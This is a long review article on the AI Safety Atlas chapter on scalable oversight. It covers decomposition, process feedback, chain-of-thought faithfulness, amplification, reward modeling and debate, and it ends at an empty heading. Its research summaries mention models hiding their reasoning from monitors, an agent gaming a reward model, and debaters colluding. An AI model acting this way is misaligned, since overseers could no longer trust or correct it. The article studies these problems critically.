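# The Scalable Oversight Chapter of the AI Safety Atlas

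## The chapter: its contents, revisions and use in courses

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that even experts cannot judge unaided. Developers train current language models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers have proposed several ways around this limit, such as splitting a hard task into smaller ones or having two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Many newcomers learn the subject in short courses and reading groups, some of which use the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook with a chapter on scalable oversight.

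The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris organisation that works on teaching and AI governance, publishes the Atlas. Markov Grey writes most of the text and in 2025 was the project's only full-time worker. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, sets the scientific direction, and Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet contributed as authors. Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, advise the team. The book lists Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, as its funder.

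*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) covers the field in nine chapters. The first four are about capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. The book treats the other five as a technical sequence on evaluations, specification, generalization, scalable oversight and interpretability. Before reaching chapter 8, on scalable oversight, readers learn in chapter 6 how developers train models on human feedback, and in chapter 7 why a model might pursue goals that nobody intended or deceive the people who test it. Chapter 9 turns to the inside of the network, which provides evidence that does not depend on judging a model's answers.

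*Scalable Oversight* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) lists a core reading time of 85 minutes and was last updated on 1 July 2024. The first of its six sections sets out the problem. The next three cover task decomposition, process oversight (feedback on each step of a model's work, not only on the final answer) and iterated amplification (repeatedly strengthening the overseer with AI help and training a model to imitate the result). The fifth covers debate between models, and the last covers ways to test oversight methods and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. The debate section takes up about 55,000 of the chapter's 121,000 characters on CeSIA's site, or 46 percent.

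### Training signals and fuzzy tasks

The opening section, CeSIA's *Oversight*, starts with the training signal, which is any input that guides an AI system's learning. In supervised learning, the signal is the correct label for each example. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it is a reward, such as points in a game. For a language model, the signal is first the actual next word of a text and later human ratings of the model's responses.

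Some training signals are easy to generate. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, needed no human opinion of its moves because a computer can use the rules to determine who won each game. Summaries are harder to score. A good summary is accurate, coherent and interesting, but readers disagree about what interests them, and nobody has a formula that scores the whole. Grey and Segerie call such tasks fuzzy. They also include driving through a busy city, where traffic law and safety sometimes conflict, and aligning AI with human values.

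The usual way to get a signal for a fuzzy task is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. This rewards the answers raters like, which are mostly the right ones as long as raters can judge the work. But if the output is a program of ten thousand lines with one subtle flaw, a rater who misses the flaw will reward the program, and training will push the model towards work that looks sound to that rater. CeSIA says that people can give feedback only on what they can still evaluate. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that restore the signal when people can no longer evaluate the work unaided, during training or after deployment.

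This account conflates fuzzy tasks with tasks that are too complex for experts. Summarizing a news article is a fuzzy task, but anyone who has read the article can judge the summary, and RLHF works reasonably well there. Whether a program has an exploitable flaw is a question with a definite answer, but even experts can fail to find it. Grey and Segerie aim scalable oversight at tasks that are both fuzzy and too complex for experts. In practice, researchers mostly test the methods on questions with definite answers, because they need an answer key to tell whether the overseer got it right. Success on those questions doesn't show whether the same method would help with questions of value or taste, which have no answer key.

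The section also repeats an encouraging argument that Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made in 2022. A few years earlier, advanced AI seemed likely to come from agents that learned from scratch in games and would know little about human values. Language models start out knowing a lot about what people care about, and they don't start out as agents with goals of their own, so Leike thought they might be easier to align. His argument is about models that have been through only the first phase of training. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning to turn these models into agents, so his point about agency has held up less well than his point about human values.

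### Whether checking is easier than doing

Grey and Segerie write that this kind of oversight is viable only if verifying a piece of work is easier than generating it. They also prefer tasks that can be split into parts, but do not require this. In Sudoku, their model case, filling in the grid takes search and backtracking, while checking a completed nine-by-nine grid takes 27 inspections, one for each row, column and box.

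Computer scientists have a precise version of the contrast. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. The class NP contains the problems whose yes answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check within the same kind of bound. Formally, a problem L belongs to NP if there are a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

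x ∈ L if and only if V(x, w) accepts for some w of length at most p(|x|).

For Sudoku on boards of any size, x is the partly filled grid and w is a completed one. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have no fast algorithm for finding an answer, even though a fast one can check it.

Grey and Segerie conclude from this that if P ≠ NP, people might be able to hand alignment research itself to AI models and check the results. This does not follow. Solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly by definition, and that would remain true even if P = NP. P ≠ NP adds only that finding solutions is sometimes hard, which is less useful to an overseer. An overseer needs to know that the task at hand can be checked quickly, and no theorem about NP shows this for a research plan. The conjecture also concerns only the worst case.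 It implies that no fast algorithm solves every instance of certain problems, but implies nothing about how hard typical instances are. Fuzzy tasks fall outside the framework because they lack the checker V.

Grey and Segerie give everyday examples of checking being easier than doing: reading a football scoreboard is easier than playing well, comparing phones by their reviews is easier than building one, and a manager can assess an employee without doing the job. These examples are weaker than they look, because referees have already done the verifying behind the scoreboard, and the reviews sum up months of use by other people. Peer review comes closest to overseeing an AI researcher, and Grey and Segerie concede that it can be tough, though less so than producing the research.

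Grey and Segerie also give counterexamples to the premise that checking work is easier than producing it. An attacker needs only one vulnerability in a program, while the person checking it has to rule out all of them, and they write that verifying complete security is harder than writing the software. The premise is false for this task, and complexity theory helps explain why. A vulnerability is a short certificate that a program is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the attack. The claim that no input of a given length breaks the program has no short certificate in general, if most theorists are right that the complexity classes NP and coNP differ. Safety claims about AI are usually of this second kind, since "the model will not deceive its users" is a claim about all situations. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers therefore want a proof of alignment, not just tests in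 particular cases, and call such a proof extremely difficult.

Proof-checking software can verify a mathematical proof line by line, but this helps only when someone can state the task formally. Every other kind of task needs its own argument for the premise. The techniques in the rest of the chapter make most sense as attempts to create an easy check where none exists, for instance by dividing work into pieces that a person can inspect or by rewarding an opposing model for finding an error.

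### From seminar notes to textbook

The chapter began as teaching notes. *AI Alignment (2023)*, a course from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for work on AI risk, had units called "Task decomposition for scalable oversight" and "Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight". Segerie, who then led the AI safety unit of the Paris group EffiSciences, taught a similarly structured course at the École normale supérieure (ENS). Segerie's *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* (2023) is his write-up of the session of 16 March 2023. That October, in *AI Safety 101*, Grey began a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong under the name markov (2023). The sequence came to include Segerie's write-up, a post on debate and another on unrestricted adversarial training, in which one AI system searches for inputs that make another behave badly.

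In its first appeal on Manifund, a charitable funding website, the team estimated that the book was half finished and explained why it was writing one when reading lists already existed. The team said that in courses built from links, a single paper could assume background that newcomers lacked, so students followed its links to further papers and fell behind. In the groups Grey had attended, about half the participants had left by the fourth week, and groups that started with ten or twelve people often ended with two or three. The team also reported that 90 percent of participants in ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials. Segerie had founded ML4Good and taught there, so the comparison was not independent.

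Segerie's 2023 notes on oversight opened with sandwiching, a test in which non-experts try to get expert-level answers from a model and experts score the result. In the book's 2024 chapter, sandwiching comes at the end, with other ways of evaluating oversight. Adversarial training, a topic promised in the appeal, has no section of its own. The closing section is on weak-to-strong generalization, which was not in the appeal's outline.

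The text of 1 July 2024 has an AI-generated audio version, and Grey and Segerie publish a list of errors in the audio. Some are trivial, such as a mispronounced abbreviation, but they also say that sandwiching, 21 minutes in, is "extremely poorly explained" and that everything after 22 minutes is "sloppy". The written text is a better source for at least that part.

In 2025 the team applied to Manifund again for funding. They reported that readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7, against a target of 4.5. They didn't give the number of raters or a separate score for chapter 8. They had begun using AI tools to survey the literature, but only for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter, not for scalable oversight. The smallest grant they requested, €47,000 for six months, would have paid for revisions to the chapters on strategies, specification,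 generalization and interpretability. Revising the scalable oversight chapter would have required the next funding level, €94,000 over a year, which covered all nine chapters. The team estimated that each section would take 20 hours or more, so the chapter's six sections would need at least 120 hours. They warned that "our content could become outdated faster than we can update it manually."

Since then, the visible work has been on other parts of the book. *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026) lists two papers that Segerie and Grey published in 2025 on subjects of Atlas chapters, one on AI risks and one on safety evaluations, but none on oversight. CeSIA's *Impact* also lists a series of video lectures. The copy of chapter 8 that CeSIA hosts on GitHub is still dated 1 July 2024 and includes no research published after that date.

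### Who teaches from it

The figures on course use come from the project itself. The first column below is from the 2025 appeal, and the second is from a later CeSIA page.

| Programme | Appeal on Manifund | Later figures from CeSIA |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good bootcamps | 250 students a year | 250 a year |
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | about 100 a year | about 100 a year |
| AI Safety Collab, an international programme of study groups | about 80 | more than 300 in the second quarter of 2025 |
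| University of British Columbia (UBC), Vancouver | 30 to 50 | 30 to 50 per cohort |

CeSIA puts the total at more than 1,000 students, and projects from web traffic that another 7,300 people a year read the book on their own. The team describes adoption as largely organic, meaning that course organisers found the book without marketing. That description fits only some of the courses in the table. Segerie founded ML4Good and teaches the seminar at the two ENS schools, and those programmes account for about 350 of the 460 to 480 students in the appeal, roughly three quarters. The other two adopters are better evidence of outside demand, and both used the book again in later rounds. Josh Thorsteinson, who organised the course at UBC, called it the best and most up-to-date introduction he knew. He is also named in chapter 8's acknowledgements, though it is normal for teachers to give feedback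 on a textbook they use.

CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses* lists some thirty past courses that used the book, in places from Gothenburg to India, several of them local branches of AI Safety Collab. It also credits one Collab cohort with a record 236 participants in more than 30 countries. However, enrolment is a poor guide to how many people reach chapter 8 of a nine-chapter book. AI Safety Collab's evaluation of its own winter 2023 round found that 118 people applied, 63 attended at least one session and 30 completed the course, half of them on the alignment track. Weekly attendance fell from about 90 percent to about 40 percent by week eight.

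There is little evidence that courses assign the oversight chapter in particular, because CeSIA lists programmes, not chapters. The closest case is the *AI Safety Fellowship*, a reading group at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, in March and April 2026. Its organisers named the Atlas as their core text and spent the last of four weeks on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, which matches only chapter 8. Participants did all their reading during the session, in 40 minutes, which is less than half of the chapter's stated reading time, so they can have read only part of it. ML4Good also covered the subject, but one participant, who wished for more technical content, recalled in *Reflections on ML4Good* that the organisers ran it mainly as a discussion group.

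Other courses teach the same subject without the Atlas. BlueDot Impact's *Scalable oversight* assigns 100 minutes of reading, starting with an introductory article and then moving to the original papers on iterated amplification, debate and weak-to-strong generalization. The Atlas team wanted to replace this linked reading list. The list is harder for beginners, but they can read about the experiments and their limits in the original papers, while Atlas readers rely on Grey and Segerie to have summarized them correctly.

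The student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has moved further from the Atlas's plan. Its *Control & Scalable Oversight* covers both subjects in a single week. Of the four core readings, only BlueDot's is an introduction to scalable oversight. Another is about monitoring a model's written reasoning, and the other two are about AI control, the study of how to prevent catastrophe even if a model is working against its overseers. The original debate and amplification papers are now listed as further reading. Grey and Segerie cover control in the Atlas's chapters on strategies and evaluations, so a course that assigned only chapter 8 would largely miss it.

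## Task decomposition, process oversight, amplification and recursive reward modeling

### Splitting a task into parts

When nobody can judge a whole piece of work, people may still be able to judge its parts. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition* gives the example of summarizing a book by summarizing each paragraph, then combining those summaries into summaries of pages, chapters and finally the book. A good decomposition, on this account, has three properties. It is recursive, so people can split a subtask again if it is still too hard. Its subtasks are independent, so different workers can do them in parallel without knowing about the others. Its results are composable, meaning that together they solve the original problem.

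The example comes from an OpenAI experiment. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes training versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarized the chunks, then summarized the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, human labelers wrote summaries or compared two of the model's, using only the text the model had received. Having labelers read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item of feedback.

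CeSIA reproduces the diagram of this method but not its results, which were modest. Wu and colleagues tested it on 40 popular books from 2020, with raters who had read them. On a scale of 1 to 7, just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15 percent scored a 5. On average, its summaries scored well below human ones, and many read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the subtasks, because errors at each level carried over into the next.

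The subtasks were not independent, because later passages made little sense alone. Wu and colleagues therefore also gave the model its summaries of earlier passages, which made each subtask depend on the ones before it. This supplies context from earlier in the book but not from later. In a mystery, a detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of the ending, and by then the summary of chapter 2 has left it out. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, which was given only that passage, summarized it as a marriage proposal. A slow build-up of resentment is even harder to capture, because each sign of it is too minor for a chapter summary, so even perfect chapter summaries would lose the theme.

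An overseer of AI systems faces the same problem. Someone who reviews a program one function at a time can approve every function and miss a flaw in how two of them interact. One remedy is to make the interaction its own subtask. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) does this in a network security example, with separate subtasks for attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might combine. But the overseer has to suspect an interaction before asking about it. Wu and colleagues thought a learned way of splitting the book might work better than their fixed one, though perhaps not for themes spread thinly across the book.

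Ought, a research non-profit, applied decomposition to thinking itself and called this factored cognition. CeSIA quotes Ought's definition, which requires only "many small and mostly independent tasks" and is therefore less strict than CeSIA's own requirement. In one of Ought's examples, a research question about the antibiotic azithromycin is split into ever simpler questions until a single query to a language model can answer each. Models can also learn to split tasks. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, a 2025 project, trains a model to divide problems into parts that a weaker model can solve, and rewards it when the recombined answer is correct. This reward requires a way to check the answer, which an overseer lacks on the hardest tasks.

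### Feedback on each step

Process oversight applies the same idea to the steps of one model's reasoning, while outcome feedback covers only the final answer. CeSIA's *Process Oversight* gives two reasons to prefer feedback on the steps: it shows where a solution went wrong, and it rewards a method people approve of, which leaves less room for gaming the score. CeSIA cites two experiments in mathematics but gives no figures from either.

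Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used grade-school problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and also how often a correct answer rested on at least one wrong step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems. Their labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first error in each. From these marks they trained a reward model, a model that scores solutions, to estimate the probability p that each step is correct. The score of a solution with n steps is the product

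p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

| Measure | Outcome feedback | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues: wrong final answers, no reward model | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Uesato and colleagues: wrong final answers, with a reward model | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Uesato and colleagues: correct answers with a wrong step, best result | 12.4% | 3.8% |
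| Lightman and colleagues: correct answers on 234 recent exam questions | 63.8% | 72.9% |

On the main test, the process-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the 500 problems. The two reward models in the last row were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical data, and process feedback again performed better.

The third row matters most for oversight because someone who checks only final answers would never see those errors. Reducing them does not always require step labels, though. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model on final answers alone and found that its scores agreed more with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels. Training against that reward model reduced the error rate from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

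These experiments give little support for CeSIA's suggestion that process feedback may also suit fuzzy tasks and long-term planning. Lightman's labelers saw the correct final answer while they marked the steps, and Uesato's saw a full reference solution, so neither experiment tested whether people can supervise the steps of a problem they could not otherwise check. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward model only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so they could not see whether that model would learn to write steps that merely look right.

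Step labels also take a lot of work to produce. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls them the gold standard for finding the faulty step, but an expert or a formal verifier has to check every step. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems that generate the labels automatically. The usual method is to sample many continuations from a step and count how many reach the correct answer. This takes little human labor, but it credits a step for tending to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it. The safety argument for process oversight depends on people approving the steps.

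CeSIA's other example of process oversight is procedural cloning, in which a model learns to reproduce an expert's intermediate steps, such as a search through a maze, before copying the expert's action. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning* (2022), the method generalized to new mazes and games much better than copying actions alone, but it needed more computation.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

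A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is useful to an overseer only if it reflects how the model reached that answer. CeSIA sets three conditions for this. The reasoning must cause the answer rather than justify one already settled, it must be complete, and it must be straightforward, with no messages hidden in the wording.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by tampering with the text. They took a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests, and did four things to its reasoning:

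- They cut it short and asked for an answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced all of it with dots.
- They had a language model reword it.

The results varied widely between tasks. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning does not come merely from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in its wording. The reasoning may still be incomplete, since Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models can leave out factors that demonstrably drove their answers, such as a hint in the question.

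CeSIA also warns that this kind of oversight "might only be reliable for smaller models". Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks tested. But they measured faithfulness by how much the answer depended on the written reasoning, and a large model can answer an easy question without writing any. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the test on three families of models and found that the measure correlated strongly with accuracy once it was corrected for a model's tendency to favour certain answer letters.

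More recent evidence suggests the opposite for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had 25 open-weight models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes. Xin changed one written step to a wrong but possible arrangement and checked whether the final answer followed the change. In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the change 16 to 18 percent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100 percent of the time at 14 billion. Without written steps, even the largest models were guessing on four or more swaps. The task is artificial, and the models are small by today's standards. Xin also switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, so the result may not apply to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering.

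Reasoning models became common only after the chapter's last update, and findings on how faithful their reasoning is are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three of them were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though the test used only one kind of hint. According to Xin, Young (2026) compared twelve reasoning models and found that training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model mentioned using a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

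Researchers now separate faithfulness from monitorability, as in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). Monitorability is roughly whether someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour, which is closer to what an overseer needs. Xin reports that Wang and colleagues (2026) found more capable models less monitorable on the whole, which gives CeSIA's worry some support. But Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the written steps to do the task. Someone choosing where to rely on written reasoning should therefore give more weight to whether the task forces the model to write its steps down than to the model's size.

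More importantly, CeSIA recommends both rewarding a model's reasoning and reading it for warning signs, but doesn't mention that these conflict. Baker and colleagues (2025) showed that training pressure on the chain of thought can lead models to hide what they are doing. If developers reward steps that look good to raters, good-looking steps become weaker evidence of good behaviour.

CeSIA points out that even honest reasoning can leave out harms. People have driven species to extinction by clearing forests without ever thinking about the species, and an AI system's plan could similarly cause harm that appears nowhere in its reasoning. The overseer would have to foresee that harm without help from the reasoning.

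### Amplification and distillation

Process oversight requires an overseer who understands every step. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification* covers ways to strengthen that overseer, by pooling several experts, adding AI assistants or splitting up the task. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) turns this into a training loop, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out for a human H and a model X:

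1. Train X until it can answer some simple questions.
2. Amplify: give H a harder question, along with several copies of X as helpers.
3. Decompose: H asks the copies subquestions and combines their answers into one.
4. Distill: train X to give that combined answer directly, without the helpers.
5. Repeat with the improved X.

In symbols, Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplify(H, Xₙ)). Distillation keeps the amount of computation down. If every question led to five subquestions, ten levels of splitting would produce 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, questions at the lowest level. Once X has learned to answer the lower-level questions, each new round needs only five calls to it.

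CeSIA's version differs from the 2018 method in two ways. It describes distillation as compressing a large model into a smaller one, but in the 2018 method X keeps its size and learns to do alone what a team of its copies did. And in CeSIA's medical example, experts review the combined diagnosis before retraining, but IDA is meant for tasks where nobody can judge the finished work.

Christiano compared the loop to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero's network suggests promising moves, a search of 1,600 steps uses those suggestions to choose a better move, and the network then learns to predict the search's choice. The network corresponds to X and the search to amplification. A game of Go always ends with a winner, which corrects the network if it drifts, but IDA has no such outside check. In the comments on the post, one person agreed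 that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense better grounded, while another suggested that IDA is grounded too, because the human eventually has to answer without a helper.

The 2018 experiments showed that the loop can run without that check. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path in a network. In another, the model had to apply a shuffle σ of up to 64 items k times over. That problem splits neatly, because

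σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

so a model that can apply the shuffle 8 times can help to apply it 16 times. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions per task, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled answers. But a hand-written program took the place of the human. As Christiano and colleagues say, the experiments reveal nothing about whether people can split up real problems.

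### Errors that add up

Amplification combines many decisions, and each one can fail. CeSIA gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time. If ten such decisions go into a result and any failure ruins it, the result fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 percent.

Reliability amplification means lowering that rate, and one of CeSIA's suggestions is to run three copies of a model and take a majority vote. If the copies fail independently, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of them do:

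3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent.

At least one of ten such votes would fail only 0.3 percent of the time. But copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. Suppose a tenth of the failures are shared, so all three copies fail together on 0.1 percent of cases. Voting then can't bring the failure rate below 0.1 percent, and at least one of ten decisions fails about 1 percent of the time. In practice the overlap can be far larger. When Uesato and colleagues took the most common answer from 96 samples of one model, it was still wrong on 22.3 percent of problems. CeSIA's other suggestion, checking the result with a different algorithm, is sounder because a different method is less likely to fail in the same places.

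Security amplification aims to make it exponentially harder for an attacker to find inputs that make the model misbehave. Voting is weak here too, since an input that works on one copy of the model will probably work on the others. CeSIA states the goal but describes no working method.

### Whether the loop preserves alignment

CeSIA ends by listing seven limitations of IDA, without ranking them by importance or giving evidence. Experiments provide evidence on some of them. Distillation does lose some ability, but the loss was small in the toy tasks, where X was always somewhat less accurate than the team it imitated. Errors accumulated in the book summaries. The toy tasks needed a manageable amount of computation, but those experiments didn't test the limits of human overseers or of decomposition.

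The most important condition is that distillation preserves alignment, and there is almost no evidence on whether it does. Training makes X match the team's answers on the training questions, but it doesn't determine what X does on other inputs. A model with different aims could give the same answers for as long as doing so served those aims. The 2018 experiments measured only accuracy on problems with a single right answer, so they could not have detected a difference in aims. Distillation also discards the visible steps. Christiano and colleagues note that X may solve a task in a totally different way from the human's decomposition, so the overseer loses the legible process that CeSIA argued for in the previous section.

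One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* called safe distillation the hardest part of the approach. A reply proposed adversarial training, verification and tools for looking inside the model. The commenter doubted that a model trained under such restrictions could compete with one trained without them. Christiano had put the chance that the basic strategy could work at "perhaps as high as 50%".

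Amplification also has to preserve alignment, and aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. Christiano thought that AlphaGo Zero's search, for example, would not preserve alignment if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. He was more hopeful about letting an already aligned model think for longer. The 2025 project on learned decomposition still lists the step from aligned parts to an aligned whole as an open question.

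### Recursive reward modeling

The chapter covers recursive reward modeling in one sentence, in section 8.6. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) starts from the same setup as RLHF. People first train an agent, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided. The method is recursive because A₁ then helps them judge A₂'s work on a harder task, A₂ helps with A₃, and so on. If A₂ writes a fantasy novel, assistants might help people judge it by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and tracking how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and people can train an assistant for it in the same way.

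Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the assisted human produces an answer and the model copies it. In recursive reward modeling, the assisted human only has to judge an answer, so the agent can find solutions that the human and the assistants could recognize but not produce. But the agent may also find answers that fool the reward model. In one Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, an agent trained against a fixed reward model earned ever higher predicted scores while its actual game score collapsed. The agent can also sacrifice any quality that the assistants don't check. Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent grow into larger ones in the next.

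A student who relies on the chapter therefore learns the imitation version of amplification but misses recursive reward modeling, the version closest to how developers train language models today. The student would also misread the chapter's main example, a book summarizer that Wu and colleagues describe as a form of recursive reward modeling. Labelers used the model's lower-level summaries to judge its higher-level ones, and the model then trained on a reward learned from those judgements. Research on AI-written critiques, which help people find flaws in a model's work, takes the same approach. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, has a subsection on recursive reward modeling that would fill the gap.

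## Debate between AI models before a judge

In recursive reward modeling, AI assistants help a person judge another model's work. Debate gives that job to an opposing model, which earns its reward by exposing flaws. CeSIA's *Debate* uses the example of a new cancer drug. Two copies of a language model debate whether the drug works, one arguing that it does and the other that it doesn't. A human judge reads the transcript and decides which side made the stronger case. The winner gets a positive reward, and the loser gets a negative reward or nothing. The game is meant to be zero-sum, so that neither side gains by leaving the other's mistakes unchallenged.

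Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), though Grey and Segerie date the paper to 2017. In the original version, the debaters pick their own answers and may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. Grey and Segerie justify this as a way to simulate a model that people can't trust. That makes sense for testing judges, but in training it would reward a model whenever it convinced the judge of a false answer.

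### What perfect debaters could prove

CeSIA leaves out the mathematical result behind the proposal. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and asked which questions H could settle if the debaters played perfectly. With no debaters, H can answer the questions in P. If one debater, Alice, may present evidence x, H can settle the questions in NP. If a second debater, Bob, may reply with y, Alice wins only when some piece of evidence survives every possible reply:

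∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). She states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it again. After 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

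Bob has to know which half is wrong, and the theorem guarantees this by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two search programs, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a classifier, which had to decide between their claims. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels chosen in a debate. The program arguing for the false digit had to name it in advance; without that requirement, accuracy was only 74.4 percent. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's colour, whereas a language model can make false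 statements.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

The proposal rests on the 2018 paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Grey and Segerie also assume that judges can recognise the better argument and that models can put their reasoning into words. They support the central claim by arguing that a false story has more points to attack, as cross-examination in court shows. But they also describe tricks that could help a dishonest debater, who can make a misleading point in one sentence that takes a page to rebut, exploit an ambiguous word, or save a false claim for the last turn, when nobody can answer it. Irving and colleagues also worried that people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion.

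Grey and Segerie suggest that a vote among enough judges can reduce the number of false claims accepted to zero. This requires the judges to err independently and each to be right more than half the time. If 101 independent judges are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If a clever argument lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 2 percent of the time.

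The chapter also warns that the debaters might collude to end a debate inconclusively if both would benefit. They can't both benefit in a strictly zero-sum game, but CeSIA's training recipe adds small rewards for pointing out flaws and making good rebuttals, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Two debaters could then earn these rewards by planting easy errors for each other to find.

### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

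A debater needs three abilities: generating arguments, discriminating good ones from bad ones, and critiquing, which means explaining what is wrong. Grey and Segerie take a gap between the first two as a sign that a model is better at writing arguments than at recognising their flaws. Recent evidence suggests that the reverse is usually true. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge models on code and logic. In every pair, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them.

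The gap between discriminating and critiquing matters more for debate. If a model can tell that an answer is wrong but doesn't explain why, the judge learns nothing useful from it. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied this gap in 2022 using text summaries. People who had AI-written critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. That figure doesn't measure whether their verdicts were correct, and AI critics also report flaws that don't exist. In later OpenAI work on code, teams of people and AI critics caught about as many bugs as the AI critics alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

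Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to critique. According to Grey and Segerie, the gap between discriminating and critiquing was small but did not shrink as models grew.

### What judges gained from debate

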